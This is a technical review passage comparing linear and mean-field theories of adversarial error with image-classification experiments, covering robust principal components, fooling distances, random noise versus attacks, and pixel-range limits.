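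Predicting adversarial error also requires an accurate estimate of the weight vector's length, which matters little for clean error. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 1 on a direction with variance 1 and another weight of 1 on a direction with variance 0.0001. The second weight adds only 0.01% to the variance of the score, but it makes the weight vector 41% longer, so an ℓ2 attack of a given size can change the score by 41% more. Images have many directions with almost no variance, so a small error in the estimated covariance can seriously distort the predicted adversarial error while barely affecting the predicted clean error.

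Many of the successful predictions on images used random features, which are unsuitable for this test. Changing the pixels x changes the features erf(Fx) by an amount that depends on the image, so D is no longer constant. Raw pixels and principal components avoid this problem. Projecting onto principal components preserves ℓ2 distances, and a classifier trained on the projected images is unaffected by perturbations in the discarded directions. The budget must also be in the same units as the inputs. MNIST pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, have an overall standard deviation of about 0.31, so a change of 0.1 per pixel becomes 0.32 after standardisation.

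The test should cover several attack budgets without fitting anything to the attacked images. If it uses only one budget and the reach is adjustable, a Gaussian can match any measured increase in error.

### Equal clean errors with unequal robustness

An invented example shows how much two distributions with the same clean error can differ. Suppose each class contains equal numbers of hard and easy images. The margins have mean 0.35 for the hard images and 2.15 for the easy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.436 in both cases. Across all images, the margins have mean 1.25 and variance 1. The substitute distribution is a single Gaussian with this mean and variance.

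| Reach of the attack | Error with two kinds of image | Error of the Gaussian substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 46.8% | 40.1% |
| 1.5 | 53.2% | 59.9% |

The clean errors agree, but the substitute underestimates the error by 9 percentage points at a reach of 0.5. At a reach of 1.5 it overestimates the error, because the attack succeeds on nearly all the hard images but few of the easy ones.

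For small budgets, the boundary error is approximately p(0)·D, where p(0) is the probability density of the margin at zero. In the example, this density is 0.33 for the invented images and 0.18 for the substitute. The clean error is the area under the density curve below zero, so two distributions can have the same clean error but very different densities at zero.

### Experiments on vehicles and clothing

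Tanner and colleagues tested parts of their theory on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They used the car and truck images from CIFAR-10 and kept the first 2,500 principal components. For Fashion-MNIST, they kept 500 components and separated the odd-numbered classes from the even-numbered ones.

They first trained a classifier without attacks, then calculated a robustness score for each component. The score is the component's contribution to the margins, summed over the images, minus a term for the attack. They called components scoring above a cutoff robust and the others non-robust. Finally, they attacked all components, only the robust ones, or only the non-robust ones.

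| | Cars and trucks | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 22.25% | 3.97% |
| Adversarial error, all components attacked | 26.45% | 6.32% |
| Adversarial error, robust components attacked | 22.30% | 4.51% |
| Adversarial error, non-robust components attacked | 26.45% | 5.78% |

CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images of cars and trucks, so the full attack changed 84 correct answers and the attack on robust components changed one. The pattern agrees with the block feature model, in which a few vulnerable directions account for most of the boundary error. However, Tanner and colleagues set the cutoffs by hand, at 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for Fashion-MNIST, so that the non-robust components would explain most of the boundary error. The split therefore shows that such a grouping exists but does not independently confirm the theory.

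The attack on robust components may also have been weaker than the budget allowed. In the formula for the robustness score, the attack lowers the margin in proportion to ‖w_S‖²/‖w‖, where w_S contains the weights on the attacked components. This is the effect of taking the worst attack on all components and deleting the part outside the chosen group. An attack that uses the whole budget on the chosen components lowers the margin in proportion to ‖w_S‖ instead. With the weaker attack, the effects of attacking each group separately add up to the effect of the full attack, as they do in the clothing results, where boundary errors of 0.54 and 1.81 points sum to the full attack's 2.35. If the weaker attack was used, a full-strength attack on the robust components would cause a boundary error of about 1.1 points, twice the reported value.

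A second experiment compared three defences used in adversarial training. The training attack was either uniform across components, proportional to their variance, or inversely proportional to it. Tanner and colleagues found the uniform and inverse defences more effective than the proportional one, as the theory suggests. On cars and trucks, the clean error was 19.4% with the uniform defence, 20.4% with the inverse one and 22.05% with the proportional one. All three are below the undefended classifier's 22.25%, whereas the theory for unlimited data predicts that defences raise the clean error.

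This isn't necessarily a contradiction. With 10,000 training images and 2,500 components, α is only 4, and the undefended classifier had a training error of 7.5% against a test error of 22.25%. A classifier that overfits this much benefits from almost any regularisation, including adversarial training. On the clothing images, where α can reach 120, the defences left the clean error almost unchanged, at 3.88% to 3.91%.

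Both experiments support the qualitative claim that low-variance directions are the vulnerable ones. Neither tests whether the formulas predict the error rates correctly, because Tanner and colleagues did not put the covariances of the images into the self-consistent equations or compute a predicted adversarial error.

### A later test with a fitted teacher

Vilucchio and colleagues returned to image data in 2026 to test their results on consistent attacks. They used the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The true scoring rule for these images is unknown, so they constructed one. They mapped each image to 784 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random weighted sums of the pixels, and trained a linear support vector machine on them. They then used this machine as the teacher to relabel every image. They gave the student noisy features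 computed from the Fourier features, as in the latent-variable model, and trained it adversarially with an ℓ∞ attack.

Averaged over ten repetitions with 1,000 test images each, the consistent boundary error rose with the number of features. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of training examples. Vilucchio and colleagues say this behaviour qualitatively agrees with their Gaussian theory, but they do not compare the measured errors with predicted values.

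The test also differs from real image classification. The attacker perturbs the Fourier features, usually producing values that no image could have, because the squares of the sine and cosine of the same angle must sum to 1. The teacher assigns the labels, so the task is linear by construction. The scale of the random sums also matters, but the paper does not give it. If the random weights were standard Gaussian and the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the angles for two different images would typically differ by several radians. Their features would then be almost unrelated, and a model that ignores image structure would be expected to do well.

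No one seems to have tested predictions of adversarial error numerically on real images with real labels. Such a test would take little extra work, since the earlier comparisons of clean error already required the class means, covariances and trained weights.

### The fooling distance in deeper networks

Evidence from deeper networks is older and less direct. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured how accuracy falls with the attack budget in models ranging from linear classifiers to the large image networks of the time. Their "adversarial error" is the loss of accuracy caused by the attack, which this report calls the boundary error.

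Cubuk and colleagues start their estimate from the gap Δ between a network's highest and second-highest class scores. As the size ε of a small perturbation grows, the gap closes at a roughly constant rate Γ, so the attack succeeds when ε reaches the fooling distance Δ/Γ. The rate differs between images, but they replace it with its average over the data set, which they call a mean-field approximation. The estimated fraction of images that an attack of size ε can fool is then the fraction whose gap Δ is smaller than ε times the average rate.

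For a single-layer classifier with two classes, the rate is the same for every image, so the approximation is exact. For deeper networks, the estimate was strongly correlated with the measured fooling distance on MNIST test images, but it can still be biased. At small budgets, only images near the boundary are at risk, so the average should be taken over those images. If attacks affect these images twice as strongly as they affect the average image, the estimate is too low by a factor of two.

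If the density of gaps at zero is finite and positive, the boundary error should grow in proportion to ε. Cubuk and colleagues fitted power laws Aε^B and found exponents B between 0.9 and 1.3 for the usual gradient attacks. They found exponents in this range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and even for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. An attack aimed at the least likely class gave exponents between 1.8 and 2.5, because it has to close a larger gap.

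These exponents fit the single-layer theory but hardly test it, because nearly any smooth distribution of scores gives a similar value. For a balanced Gaussian mixture with a clean error of 2.3%, a power law through the boundary errors at reaches of 0.1 and 0.5 has an exponent of 1.24. For the teacher-student model at a cosine of 0.9, the exponent is 1.12. The data model determines the coefficient A, but Cubuk and colleagues measured the gaps instead of predicting them from the data.

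In practice, the coefficient matters most. An attack budget of only 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255 reduced the ImageNet models' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. Adversarial training helped against larger attacks but not appreciably below this budget, where the best ordinary network lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained ones.

### Random noise and curved boundaries

In a linear classifier, random noise has to be far larger than a worst-case perturbation to change a prediction. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues looked for the same contrast in deep networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They trained convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes and found a small successful attack on as many images as possible. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of these images, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as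 the attack, and recorded whether any changed the prediction.

In their theory, the contrast arises because the boundary is flat near the image. In d dimensions, a random perturbation drawn from a ball whose radius is k times the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with probability of about Φ(−√d/k). The last column below gives the frequency, calculated from this formula, with which at least one of 2,000 perturbations should succeed at k = 10. The measured values are medians over pairs of classes, for test images.

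| | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise succeeds, k = 5 | Noise succeeds, k = 10 | Flat boundary, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |

Random noise rarely succeeded on images that were vulnerable to attack. At k = 2, it succeeded on fewer than 0.4% of the vulnerable images in each of the three collections. Two pretrained ImageNet networks were vulnerable to attacks on 94% and 97% of images, and noise ten times as large as the attack succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of these.

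The rates, however, differ greatly from those for a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise succeeded far more often than a flat boundary predicts. The attack may have missed the nearest point of the boundary and so overestimated the distance, or the boundary may bend towards the image. On Fashion-MNIST at k = 10, noise succeeded less often than predicted. An overestimated distance can't explain this, because a shorter true distance would make noise succeed more often, so the boundary must bend away from many of those images. A flat boundary explains why noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it doesn't correctly predict the success rates for these networks.

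The difference between random noise and attacks also depends on the typical distance to the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which this distance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and random noise then changes predictions about as easily as an attack does. In the mean-field models the distance stays of order one, so random noise remains less effective than an attack. As expected, training on noisy CIFAR-10 images gave little protection against attacks, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

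### A theory for one hidden layer

A more recent theory covers a network with one hidden layer. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train each layer so that the average distance between examples of different classes exceeds the average distance between examples of the same class by a chosen factor. They derive the distribution of the trained hidden activities for a given set of images and compare it with experiments on MNIST digits 0 and 1, using 100 hidden units.

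The predicted clean error fell as the amount of data increased, as it did in the experiments, and the predicted ratio of distances also matched. The images enter this theory through their products xᵢ·xⱼ, so they do not need to be replaced with Gaussian data. However, the solution is no longer a few numbers, and Ren and colleagues have to simulate the hidden activities of all training images. The comparison therefore mainly checks their derivation and provides little evidence about whether a simple model of images is adequate.

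The theory describes networks with one hidden layer and does not predict their error rate under attack, so there is no predicted value to compare with measured robustness. For attacked images, Ren and colleagues show two-dimensional maps of the hidden activities, in which the two digits still form clusters but the region between them becomes crowded. They also measure accuracy under attack in networks with three hidden layers, trained on all ten classes. Their method was more robust than ordinary training, and the deeper layers were more robust than the first.

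### Where real images depart from the formulas

Pixels have a smallest and a largest value, and the formulas ignore both. An ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε, but a black pixel cannot get darker. About 80% of the pixels in MNIST are black. If the weights were equally large and equally often positive and negative, half of these pixels could not move in the harmful direction, and the attack would lose 40% of its effect. For a single-layer classifier, the exact drop in the margin is still easy to calculate:

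D(x) = Σ |wᵢ| min(ε, rᵢ)/√d,

where rᵢ is the distance from pixel i to its limit in the harmful direction. But D now differs between images and may be correlated with the score, so moving the whole distribution by a constant no longer works. The usual formula then gives only an upper limit on the adversarial error.

Labels are enough to compute the standard adversarial error, but the consistent errors require the teacher's score, which no data set contains. A fitted teacher can provide a substitute score, but the result depends on the choice of teacher. In the extreme case, if the student serves as its own teacher, no consistent attacks exist, however vulnerable the student is.

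The theory can at most describe the last layer of a deep network, whose inputs are learned features rather than pixels. Predicting the effect of changing pixels also requires knowing how far the earlier layers can move those features, which varies from image to image. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their latent-variable model covers fixed random features but not features that change during training. Curved decision boundaries also prevent exact measurement of adversarial error, so a measured error below the prediction may only mean that the attack was too weak.
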